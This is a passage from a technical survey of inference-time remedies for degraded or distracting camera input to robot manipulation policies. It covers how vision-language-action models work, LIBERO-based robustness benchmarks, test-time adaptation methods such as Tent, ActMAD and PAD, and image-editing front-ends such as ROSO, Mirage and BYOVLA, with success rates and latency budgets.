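# Inference-time remedies for degraded camera input to robot policies

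## How a camera-driven robot policy works and where a remedy can act

A robot policy is a learned function that turns camera images, usually together with joint readings and a written instruction, into robot movements. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations, and it works best when the images it later receives resemble the recorded ones. In use, the images often differ because lenses collect dirt, lamps fail, fast motion blurs the picture, or somebody leaves a mug on the table or knocks the camera mount. The policy may then fail even though the task has not changed. A difference between training inputs and inputs in use is called distribution shift.

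Engineers can respond to degraded camera input by collecting more varied demonstrations and training again. Inference-time remedies instead act while the deployed policy is running, without retraining it on the new conditions. A remedy may clean or edit the image, draw several candidate actions and execute the best, or adjust the policy while it runs. The usual baseline is the frozen policy, whose weights do not change after training.

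### From image to movement

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a plate, a cookie box and two identical black bowls, and the instruction is to pick up the bowl beside the cookie box and place it on the plate. One camera faces the table and another sits on the robot's wrist. The policy receives both images, the joint angles and the instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Each movement is a few numbers that specify how far to shift the gripper, how to turn it and whether to close the fingers. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, which brings the gripper nearer the bowl. The cameras then take new pictures, and the policy computes a new chunk from them. This is called a replan, and a task like this one takes perhaps ten or twenty.

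Most current general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by training a vision-language model further until it outputs actions. A much-used example is π0, a model of 3.3 billion parameters that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built for several types of robot. It takes two or three camera images and produces 50 actions at a time by a method called flow matching. The computation starts from a chunk of pure random numbers. A network computes the direction in which those numbers should move to become plausible actions for the current images and instruction, the program moves them a small step that way, and the two operations repeat:

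$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the partially denoised chunk, $o$ is the observation and $v$ is the network's output. The variable $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions). π0 takes ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$. It encodes the images once per replan, and each step reruns only the smaller part of the network that produces the actions. Because the starting noise differs between calls, the same image can yield different chunks.

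An autoregressive policy produces actions as a language model produces text, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Early models of this type divided the range of every action dimension into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, so ten actions of seven numbers each took seventy tokens. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) explains why this is unrealistic for fast control. A later scheme, FAST, compresses a stretch of motion before converting it into tokens. This shortens the sequence, but the number of tokens, and therefore the computing time, varies with the motion. Some policies use neither method. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of the open model OpenVLA, computes the whole chunk in one pass by regression, so it returns the same chunk whenever it receives the same input.

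Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SimpleMemVLA* that most general-purpose VLAs condition on a single image or on a window of less than a second. So if dirt lands on the lens, the last clean image is soon gone from the input.

### Three kinds of trouble

A corruption is damage to the image signal itself, such as blur, noise, fog, low light or heavy compression. It leaves pixel values wrong or missing, and a restoration program can try to correct them by estimating the clean image from the corrupted one.

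The camera records a distractor, such as the mug beside the bowl, correctly. The fault is in the policy, whose actions change because of an object irrelevant to the task. A restoration program would therefore have nothing to repair, but a mask (a per-pixel label of what to keep, remove or edit) could be used to remove the mug from the image.

A moved camera also produces a clear image, but the policy learned in training that a bowl at a certain place in the image stands at a certain place on the table, and this relation no longer holds. A remedy needs some knowledge of the camera's position or of the scene's three-dimensional shape. Sharpening the image or removing objects from it does not restore the relation.

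All three do more harm in a robot than in an image classifier, because the robot's own movement determines its next image. Suppose blur makes the policy place the gripper two centimetres too far left. The next image then shows the gripper beside the bowl's rim, a situation the demonstrators rarely got into, so the policy has little training for it and its next action is likely to be worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the standard result for such loops, a total error on the order of $T^2\epsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task and $\epsilon$ is the error per step. If a first mistake happens with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and everything after it goes wrong too, a mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps, and the sum over all steps is about $\epsilon T^2/2$. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, they would add up to only $\epsilon T$. The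 quadratic estimate is pessimistic, since a policy that can recover from a mistake does better.

Policies trained by imitation often succeed more when the robot executes a good part of each chunk, up to a second of motion, before replanning, even though frequent replanning would let it correct itself sooner. Engineers have mostly attributed this to compounding error, since a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation and found that it accounted for only a small part of the effect in the tasks studied. The larger cause was that human demonstrators act partly from memory. For example, a person who pauses before a grasp knows how long the pause has lasted. A policy that receives only one or two frames can't tell, but executing a long chunk carries it through the pause.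 When the demonstrations came from a programmed expert that used only the current scene, replanning after every action tended to work best. Replanning more often can therefore reduce the success of a VLA trained on human data.

### LIBERO and its perturbed versions

Much of the evidence on VLAs and bad images comes from one family of simulated tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, originally to study how robots learn one task after another. VLA developers mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, and there are two identical bowls that differ only in position, as in the example above. The Object suite varies the object to pick up, the Goal suite varies what to do with a fixed set of objects, and the Long suite contains longer tasks. A small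 program checks conditions such as On(bowl, plate), and a run succeeds once all of them are true, regardless of how roughly the robot moved.

Good policies now succeed more than 95 percent of the time on these tasks, so researchers have begun to test them under altered conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 10,030 variants of the tasks, each made by changing one of seven factors: the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, or the sensor noise, which covers motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 percent on the original tasks to 76.7 percent with sensor noise and 59.7 percent with a changed viewpoint. UniVLA's fell from 95.2 percent to 25.3 and 4.3 percent, respectively. Adding irrelevant objects did much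 less harm, with only a marginal loss for five of the ten policies.

LIBERO-Plus has two easily confused scales, both running from 1 to 5. One measures noise strength; for Gaussian blur, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 10. The other measures difficulty by how many of four reference policies solved a variant, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. A "level 5" task may therefore have only mild noise. Fei and colleagues also discarded variants that all or most of their policies solved, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of disturbances.

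The wrist camera accounts for some of the differences between policies. Removing it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under changed viewpoints from 59.7 to 16.8 percent. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced all images with black frames, and success dropped almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. If a remedy is tested with only one camera degraded, part of its score may therefore come from the other camera.

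Retraining is a fairly strong baseline for inference-time remedies. Retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT with over 20,000 additional demonstrations under varied conditions raised its score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and on the viewpoint variants from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. The training data contained the same kinds of disturbance as the test, with different settings, so the result doesn't show how well retraining handles unforeseen disturbances. Newer models have also improved without such data. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75 percent on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus for the same trained model, ABot-M0.

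In November 2026, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing seven VLAs under 22 disturbances at three strengths. The policies' success rates were 79 to 97 percent on clean runs and averaged 40 to 63 percent under disturbance. On average, policies kept 78 percent of their clean success when a distractor object appeared, 46 percent under motion blur and 33 percent when something blocked part of the view. Which corruptions need a remedy depends on the policy, since under motion blur one policy kept 2 percent of its clean success and another kept 69 percent.

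### When the change comes in the middle of a task

In most of these tests the disturbance is present from the first image. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that introduces it partway through. It runs each of 8,000 cases twice, first normally (the Base run) and then with a change (the Dynamic run). The Dynamic run starts from the same state and replays the same actions until the gripper first comes near a designated object, usually the target. Then one thing changes and stays changed. A difference in outcome therefore cannot come from a different approach to the object. The eight possible changes fall into four groups: observation (the camera shifts, or noise sets in), geometry (the target or its destination moves), appearance and clutter (new lighting, new colours, or a burst of distractors), and path (an obstacle appears).

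Success rates fell for all fourteen policies in the test, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Eight were VLAs, five were world-action models (which also learn to predict how the scene will develop), and one was a hybrid. The table shows six of them.

| Policy | Type | Base success (%) | Dynamic success (%) | Observation (change in points) | Geometry | Appearance and clutter | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
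| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3 | 66.9 | −19.3 | −26.6 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7 | 65.7 | −23.1 | −24.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −43.0 | −52.4 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −16.6 | −21.2 | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| HiMem-WAM | World-action | 73.0 | 57.7 | −13.3 | −39.8 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| DiT4DiT | World-action | 65.1 | 39.4 | −49.7 | −26.6 | −16.2 | −4.5 |

Geometry and observation changes reduce performance the most, but only observation changes degrade or displace the camera input. When the bowl moves, the image is still correct and the policy responds badly to it, so a better image cannot help. Sensor noise does degrade the image, and it lowered the score of Fast-WAM, a world-action model, from 43.4 percent to 0.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that restoring the images recovered part of such a loss for X-VLA.

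The average drop can understate the harm to a weak policy. SmolVLA shows the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it had few successes to lose, and the events turned 56.1 percent of them into failures, compared with 20.8 percent for MolmoAct2.

The timing of a camera shift also affects success. In a separate experiment, X-VLA succeeded in 68.2 percent of runs with the original view, 1.3 percent when the camera had shifted before the start, and 12.4 percent when it shifted midway. For π0.5 the figures were 79.5, 51.3 and 55.3 percent. Progress made before the shift evidently helps, so a remedy tested on mid-task changes starts from a higher baseline than one tested on changes present from the first frame. At every replanning interval that Zhang and colleagues tried, success was 11 to 23 points lower with the event than without it. X-VLA did far worse when it replanned often, succeeding in 10.8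 percent of runs when it replanned after every two actions and 39.2 percent when it replanned after every sixteen.

### Four places for a remedy

A remedy can act on the image before it reaches the policy. A module that does this, called a front-end, may restore a blurred image, paint over a distractor, or mask everything except the gripper and the target. The policy stays frozen, and the same front-end can in principle serve several policies. But a front-end can also remove the object the robot is supposed to pick up, and the policy cannot recover it.

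A remedy can act on the choice among actions. The program draws several action proposals for the same observation, a separate model called a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. This suits flow-matching and autoregressive policies, which can propose different actions for the same observation, better than a regression policy, which proposes only one. Even a perfect verifier can only pick the least bad proposal if corruption has pushed them all in the wrong direction.

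Test-time adaptation changes the policy's weights during deployment, using only the data available then. For example, in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) update a small set of weights so that the new action chunk agrees better with the unexecuted end of the previous one. A bad weight update can persist for the rest of the task, whereas an edit to one image affects the policy only until the next replan.

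The fourth place is the gate, a test that determines whether to apply a remedy to the current input. The gate in the same work compares image features from consecutive replans and switches adaptation on when the features differ more than they did in normal runs. A gate can fail by missing a real corruption or by applying a remedy to a healthy image.

### Gain and clean cost

The success rate is the share of runs that complete the task. By itself it says little about a remedy, because a rise from 50 to 60 percent means one thing if the clean rate is 62 and another if it is 95. The recovered share of lost success takes this into account:

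$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{\text{remedy}} - S_{\text{frozen}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{frozen}}}$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is the frozen policy's success rate on clean images, and the other two rates are for corrupted images with and without the remedy. If the frozen policy succeeds in 90 percent of clean runs and 50 percent of corrupted ones, and a remedy raises the corrupted rate to 70 percent, it has recovered half of the loss. The retained share in LIBERO-MOR is instead disturbed success divided by clean success, which in this example is 56 percent before any remedy.

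The clean-image drop is the success a remedy loses on images that were fine to begin with. If the same policy falls from 90 to 88 percent on clean images once the remedy is on, the drop is 2 points. This can outweigh a gain of 20 points on corrupted images, because most images may be clean. With a fraction $p$ of corrupted runs, the remedy raises overall success only if $20p > 2(1-p)$, that is, if more than one run in eleven is corrupted. A good gate lowers that threshold by not applying the remedy to clean images.

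With 200 runs, a common number per condition, a measured success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the true rate is 50 percent. If a remedy lowers success on clean images by 1 or 2 points, that drop is hard to tell from zero unless the experimenters ran many more runs or, as in LIBERO-MAX, compared matched pairs.

### The delay budget

A remedy also takes time, and the robot needs commands in the meantime. In an invented example with round numbers, the controller needs a new action every 50 milliseconds (the control period). Each chunk holds 16 actions, and the robot executes 10 per replan, or half a second of motion. The policy takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk and the remedy adds 150, for a total of 250 milliseconds, or five control periods.

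In synchronous operation, the robot waits while the computer calculates the next chunk of actions. It moves for 500 milliseconds and then stands still for 250, so it spends a third of its time waiting, compared with a sixth without the remedy. In asynchronous operation, the computer starts on the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. It starts when six unused actions remain, enough for 300 milliseconds. The new chunk arrives after 250 milliseconds, so the robot never stops. However, the first new action is based on an image that is 250 milliseconds old, compared with 100 milliseconds without the remedy.

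| Remedy time (ms) | Policy plus remedy (ms) | Standstill per replan, synchronous (ms) | Standstill per replan, asynchronous (ms) | Age of image at first new action (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 400 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 500 |

If the remedy takes 400 milliseconds, the new plan arrives too late. The asynchronous robot follows the old plan for its last 300 milliseconds, however outdated it is, and then stops for 200 milliseconds until the new one arrives. Longer chunks would avoid the stop, but the robot would act on the old plan for longer. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out two further problems. Pauses change the robot's dynamics, so its motion no longer resembles the training data, and a late chunk may not continue the motion that the old one began. For example,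 the old plan may pass above an obstacle and the new one below it, so that the robot jerks violently when it switches.

Real systems have time budgets of the same order. For π0 with three cameras, Black, Brown and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds per replan on a consumer graphics card, and they replanned every 0.8 seconds, after 16 actions, on their 20-hertz arms. This leaves plenty of time for a remedy that runs while the arms move. Larger models leave less time. Black, Galliker and Levine cite 321 milliseconds for a speed-optimised OpenVLA with 7 billion parameters. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that the delay will grow as models get bigger and move to remote or weaker hardware.

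Zeng and colleagues note that in the usual simulated tests, the simulator waits while the policy computes, so a remedy that takes two seconds can have the same success rate as one that takes two milliseconds.

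## Adaptation and image editing for small visual policies (before 2024)

Researchers developed test-time adaptation in computer vision, mostly on image classifiers. They applied it to visual control in 2020, and in 2023 they began using general-purpose segmentation and image-generation models to edit the camera images of manipulation policies. The policies of this period were small, and some used images of only 84 by 84 pixels.

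### Adapting a classifier through its own confidence

Suppose a network has learned to sort clear photographs into 1,000 classes and now receives foggy ones. Nobody supplies the right answers, so adaptation needs some other quantity to improve. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the network's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability $p_c$ to each class $c$, and the entropy of its prediction is

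$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Tent adjusts the network to lower the average entropy of its predictions over a batch of test images. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. Tent lowers entropy because, on corrupted images, low-entropy predictions were right more often, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and error.

Tent adapts a network through its normalisation layers. Each of these layers subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each feature channel, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. For every batch, Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test images and moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one gradient step towards lower prediction entropy. The scales and shifts make up less than 1 percent of the parameters. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted network.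 On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 corruptions at five strengths, Tent had an error of 44.0 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone and 50.2 percent for a network trained on adversarial noise.

Confidence is an unreliable guide when the network is badly wrong. On a single image, the network can reach zero entropy by putting all the probability on the class it already favours, which is why Tent needs batches (64 images at a time on ImageNet). When a network trained on handwritten digits was applied to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. A later method, EATA, updates only on images whose entropy is below a threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023), because adapting on high-entropy images can make the network worse (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024).

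### From class labels to continuous outputs

Entropy gives no direct target for a continuous action. If a policy returns a single number for how far to move the gripper, there is no distribution whose entropy a program could compute. Some policies do return a distribution, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each action. Its entropy is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

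The mean does not appear in this expression. If blur has moved the mean two centimetres to the left, lowering the entropy concentrates the policy's distribution around the wrong position. Policies that output actions as tokens have probabilities like a classifier's, but high entropy is not necessarily a fault in them. If an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, a good policy may well split its probability between the two routes.

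Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022), in *ActMAD*, had a similar problem with object detectors for cars, which output coordinates as well as classes. Their method ignores the output and works on the activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Before deployment, a program records the mean and variance of every activation over the training images, separately for each feature and image location. During deployment it computes the same statistics for each batch $B$ and takes a gradient step on

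$$L(B) = \sum_l \left( \left|\mu_l(B) - \hat\mu_l\right| + \left|\sigma^2_l(B) - \hat\sigma^2_l\right| \right)$$

Here $l$ runs over several layers and the hats mark the recorded values. Fog shifts the activations, and the gradient step changes the network's weights to shift the activations back.

In simulated fog with 30 metres of visibility, adaptation raised the detector's average precision from 19.6 to 47.7 percent. Pooling each feature's statistics over the whole image raised it only to 38.6 percent, probably because road and sky normally occupy different parts of a driving scene. Mirza and colleagues also ran the detector through clear weather, fog, snow and rain, and it regained its original accuracy when clear weather returned. Adaptation took about 75 seconds for 3,741 images, or 20 milliseconds each.

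The batches held 30 images. Successive frames from a robot's camera look much alike, so a batch's average would reflect the stage of the task as well as the fog. Pulling that average towards the average of all training frames could erase the information that the gripper is above the bowl. ActMAD's results on VLAs appear below, with the methods that learn from the previous plan.

### Policy adaptation during deployment

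*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAD, a method that gives the policy a second task of predicting, from two successive images, which action the robot took between them. Because the action came from the robot's own policy, the robot can always compute this training signal for itself.

The network has three parts. An encoder $\pi_e$ turns an image into features, an action head turns the features into the next action, and an auxiliary head $\pi_s$ takes the features of two successive images and predicts the action between them. For continuous actions the auxiliary loss is the squared error

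$$L = \left\| a_t - \pi_s\big(\pi_e(s_t), \pi_e(s_{t+1})\big) \right\|^2$$

where $s_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. During training, the network learns both tasks together, the main one by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a reward. In deployment there is no reward, but the auxiliary loss is still available. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. A new image arrives, and the program makes a batch of 32 randomly cropped copies.
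2. The auxiliary head predicts the last action, and the program compares the prediction with the action the robot took.
3. One gradient step updates the encoder and the auxiliary head, while the action head stays fixed.
4. The updated encoder processes the new image, and the action head chooses the next action.

The updates accumulate until the episode ends. If unfamiliar colours distort the encoder's features, the prediction of how the arm moved will be wrong. Updates that reduce this error should also help the action head, which uses the same features, although this is not guaranteed. Hansen and colleagues chose to predict the action rather than the next image's features because an encoder could make those features easy to predict by outputting zeros for every image.

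They first tested PAD on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Under random colours, PAD scored higher on all nine than the same network without updates, but the gains were modest. On the walking task the score rose from 406 to 468, against 911 in the original colours, so PAD recovered 12 percent of the loss. Across the nine tasks, it recovered between 7 and 27 percent. In the original environment, PAD lowered scores by at most 25 points. A variant that discarded each update after one step did worse than PAD on seven of the nine tasks, so most tasks benefited from accumulated learning.

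The auxiliary task has to suit the main one. In a maze game with a few discrete moves, Hansen and colleagues had the network predict how many quarter turns an image had been rotated. Updating the network on this task raised the score under changed lighting from −84 to 312. When the network had to predict the action instead, updating lowered the score from 239 to −460. Even in the unchanged training maze, the score fell from 585 to −416, compared with −868 for an agent moving at random. The policy's designer must therefore choose a suitable task before deployment, since a poor choice can ruin a policy that was working well.

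Hansen and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to push a cube onto a red disc and ran it on a real arm, 25 times per condition. PAD raised the success rate from 64 to 88 percent with a patterned tablecloth and from 72 to 84 percent under flashing disco lights. The standard error of such a difference is about 12 points, so the second gain could easily be chance. The tablecloth also greatly increased friction. In a simulated test where only the physical properties changed, PAD raised success from 48 to 76 percent, so some of the gain on the tablecloth may have little to do with the image.

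PAD cannot be added to a finished policy, since the auxiliary head has to be there during training. Front-ends do not have this restriction.

### ROSO: replacing unfamiliar objects with familiar ones

Researchers used style transfer to make real camera images look like the simulator in which a policy had trained, as Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues recount in *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025). *ROSO* (Miyashita, Gahtidis and colleagues, 2023) edited single objects instead. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar knew of no other earlier work on manipulation that relied solely on editing the camera image at run time (*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, 2024).

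ROSO edits the input to a policy called CLIPort, which takes a top-down image of a table, with depth, and an instruction. CLIPort returns one point for picking something up and another for putting it down. Suppose the instruction is to put a screwdriver in a brown box, and CLIPort has never trained on screwdrivers. A detection and segmentation model finds the screwdriver and produces a mask. ROSO then rewrites the instruction to name a familiar object, such as scissors, and the image generator Stable Diffusion paints scissors into the masked area. The depth values don't change. CLIPort receives the edited image and instruction, and the robot picks up the screwdriver.

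Miyashita and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials per task. The last column applies the recovered-share formula to their counts.

| Task | Failures, familiar scene | Failures, unfamiliar scene | Failures with ROSO | Recovered share of lost success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl, new colours | 30 | 57 | 41 | 59 |
| Packing, new objects | 13 | 29 | 16 | 81 |
| Packing, new background colour | 13 | 91 | 39 | 67 |
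| Packing, new objects and background | 13 | 96 | 70 | 31 |

These shares are approximate, because the familiar packing runs used a policy trained on all 56 objects. They also favor ROSO, because Miyashita and colleagues first ran CLIPort alone and then applied ROSO only to the failures. This amounts to a perfect gate, which no deployed robot has, since it can't know before an attempt that the attempt will fail. ROSO had no chance to spoil a run that would have succeeded, so the experiment does not cleanly measure that harm.

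For packing, ROSO rescued 45 percent of the failed runs when it replaced the object with a familiar one that Stable Diffusion paints well, compared with 30 percent when it chose the familiar object closest in meaning. A green and white striped towel worked well as a replacement because its pattern makes it recognisable in almost any outline. Most of ROSO's failures came from the image editing. In others, the segmentation model missed the target or marked the wrong object. ROSO could also create a new ambiguity, for example by painting the target block the same colour as another block on the table.

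### Mirage: painting in the training robot

A policy can also fail because the robot itself looks different. *Mirage* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, February 2024) ran policies trained on one arm, a Franka, on another, a UR5. Its front-end edits each image in three steps, together called cross-painting. First, a renderer uses the UR5's joint angles and a geometric model of the arm to find and mask the pixels that show the robot. A simple inpainting algorithm then fills the gap from the surrounding pixels. Finally, the program calculates the joint angles that would put the Franka's gripper in the same position as the UR5's, renders the Franka in that posture and pastes it into the image.

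The two robots also measure positions in different coordinate frames, so Mirage converts the gripper positions that the policy receives and outputs between the two frames (state alignment). The table shows real-robot success rates for policies that use both images and gripper position.

| Task | Franka (%) | UR5, no remedy (%) | UR5, cross-painting only (%) | UR5, state alignment only (%) | UR5, both (%) |
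|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy tiger into bowl | 90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Open drawer | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Stack cups | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pepper into toaster | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Cross-painting alone did not help here because the policy still received gripper positions in the wrong frame. For policies that used only images, cross-painting alone raised success on the UR5 from zero to 20–60 percent.

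Mirage depends on camera calibration, which means knowing where the camera is and how it projects the scene. Success on the tiger task was 80 percent with a calibration error of about 10 pixels and 50 percent with an error of about 30 pixels. When the calibration is off, the mask misses parts of the real robot, which remain visible beside the painted one. A wider mask covers these parts, but around the gripper it also blurs the object the robot is about to grasp.

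If the camera has moved and depth measurements are available, Mirage can also redraw the scene from the original viewpoint. This raised success on the original robot from 60 to 80 percent after a shift of up to 5 centimetres and 15 degrees. After a shift of up to 10 centimetres, where more of the image consisted of filled-in gaps, success rose from 30 to 50 percent. Chen and colleagues assumed familiar backgrounds and lighting throughout.

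### What remained untested

Research up to the end of 2023 gave some reason for optimism about adaptation and image editing. Hansen and colleagues had argued that a policy should keep learning in deployment because engineers cannot foresee every change during training. Miyashita and colleagues considered edited observations "a viable alternative to additional training". Both views were based on work with small policies. PAD's encoder had eight convolutional layers, and a gradient step through it takes far less computation than one through a VLA with billions of parameters. The Mirage experiments did include Octo, a pretrained general-purpose policy with 93 million parameters, but only as a baseline without cross-painting.

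These experiments also did not test a corruption that begins halfway through a task. PAD's video backgrounds and disco lights changed constantly but were present from the first image. ActMAD's tests included changes of weather, but the detector's output had no effect on the next image. A robot's movements do affect what its camera sees next, and a robot that has moved wrongly in fog is still in the wrong place when the fog clears.

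These studies also gave little evidence that their methods could run in real time on a robot. Hansen and colleagues reported no computing times. Miyashita and colleagues edited their images on a separate cloud machine and moved the files by hand, which was possible because CLIPort needs only one image per pick and place. Mirage's cross-painting ran at about 40 images per second, but that was in simulation, with images of 84 by 84 pixels. On the real UR5, the controller finished each movement before the policy chose the next, so Chen and colleagues recommended Mirage mainly for slow tasks in which the scene stays still between movements.

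## Editing only the distracting regions that sway the policy (2024)

In October 2024, Hancock and colleagues introduced BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), a front-end that removes distractors from the camera image of a frozen VLA. Unlike ROSO, which repainted the object the robot was supposed to handle, BYOVLA edits only the surrounding things that measurably change the policy's actions. It finds them by feeding the policy altered images and comparing the resulting actions, so it does not need the policy's weights.

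### From a list of objects to an edited image

Suppose a robot arm in a toy kitchen has to put a carrot on a yellow plate, with an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut nearby. BYOVLA sends the first camera image and the instruction to OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o. The prompt includes five example kitchen images, each with a task and a list of the objects and backgrounds irrelevant to it. GPT-4o returns such a list for the new image. A segmentation model, Grounded-SAM2, then finds each listed item and marks its pixels with a mask.

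For each masked region, the program copies the image and alters only that region in the copy. It runs the policy on both images and compares the actions. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program edits the region; otherwise, it leaves the region unchanged. For objects, an inpainting model removes the object and fills the gap with plausible surroundings. A background such as wall tiles cannot be removed, so the program paints it a random neutral colour, repeats the comparison, and tries other colours until the difference falls below the threshold.

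The comparison therefore determines which regions BYOVLA edits. In one trial with the carrot, BYOVLA removed the towel, the orange and the donut but left the knife and the cup in the image, and the robot completed the task.

### The sensitivity score

Hancock and colleagues call the comparison a visual sensitivity probe. With the indexing slightly simplified, the score of a region $r$ in the image $o_t$ is

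$$\Delta_f(o_t, r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{7} w_j\left(a^{k}_{i,j}-\tilde a^{k}_{i,j}\right)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of actions in a chunk, and $K$ is the number of chunks sampled for each image. Each action has three numbers for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The term $a^{k}_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number of the $i$-th action in the $k$-th chunk for the original image, and $\tilde a^{k}_{i,j}$ is the same number for the altered image. The weights $w_j$ were 1 for the displacements and 0 for the rest, because rotation and gripper commands mattered little when the arm started above the object. With these weights, the score is an average distance in metres.

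In an invented example with $K=1$ and $T=3$, blurring the towel changes the three displacements by (3, 4, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0) millimetres. These differences have lengths of 5, 2 and 2 millimetres, so the score is 3 millimetres. This exceeds the 2-millimetre threshold for objects, so the program removes the towel. If blurring the knife changes each displacement by 1 millimetre, the score is 1 millimetre and the knife stays. Such small differences matter because every action is a step from the gripper's current position. An error of 2 millimetres in the same direction at each of 20 steps puts the gripper 4 centimetres off.

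To set the threshold, Hancock and colleagues blurred irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. Three quarters of the scores were below about 5 millimetres. After a few trial runs in their own kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 millimetres. For backgrounds, they used 1 millimetre and added random noise instead of blur, because blurring a wall hardly changed the actions. The tests described below took place in the same kitchen, and the threshold may need tuning again in a different one.

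If a policy samples its actions at random, even a region without influence gets a positive score, because two chunks for the same image differ by chance. A larger $K$ makes the score steadier but does not reduce it to zero, since distances are never negative and cannot cancel out. If each displacement coordinate varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.9 millimetres, a region without influence would score about 2 millimetres on average, and the program would often edit it needlessly. This problem affects Octo, for which Hancock and colleagues sampled five chunks per image. OpenVLA, as they ran it, always returns the same action for the same image, so one sample is enough.

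### Tests on a real arm

Hancock and colleagues ran their tests on a WidowX arm in a toy kitchen like those in BridgeData V2. They added five to seven everyday objects that did not block the robot's path, kept the camera fixed, and moved the target by only 1 to 3 centimetres between runs.

Octo, which has 93 million parameters, put the carrot on the plate in 67 percent of runs without distractors. Adding the five distractor objects lowered this by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA brought it back to roughly the original rate. With 30 runs per method, the standard error of such a gain is about 12 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. When yellow tiles replaced the usual background, BYOVLA raised success by about 25 points, with 15 runs per method.

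Two simpler variants did not restore Octo's original success rate with the five objects present. One skipped the probe and removed everything on GPT-4o's list. The other replaced the probe with GradCAM, a common method for finding the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Here, it combined the network's attention between image patches and instruction words with gradients that indicate how strongly the output depends on that attention, which requires access to the weights. The program edited irrelevant objects in the top quarter of the resulting map. In one trial, GradCAM missed most of the objects that affected Octo, and the robot closed its gripper too early.

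OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every run without distractors and in 60 percent of runs with them. BYOVLA raised the success rate with distractors by 20 to 25 points, recovering 50 to 63 percent of the loss. Removing everything on the list did about as well. With 15 runs per method, the standard error of the gain is about 16 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Hancock and colleagues write on their project page that BYOVLA helps OpenVLA achieve its nominal success rate, but the paper's results do not support this.

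Hancock and colleagues did not test blur or sensor noise as the disturbance, although they used both to probe the policy. There is little reason to expect BYOVLA to help with either, since removing irrelevant objects from a fully blurred image does not make the carrot any sharper. The probe would probably also become less reliable, because blurring an already blurred towel changes it little.

### Why removing every distractor can hurt

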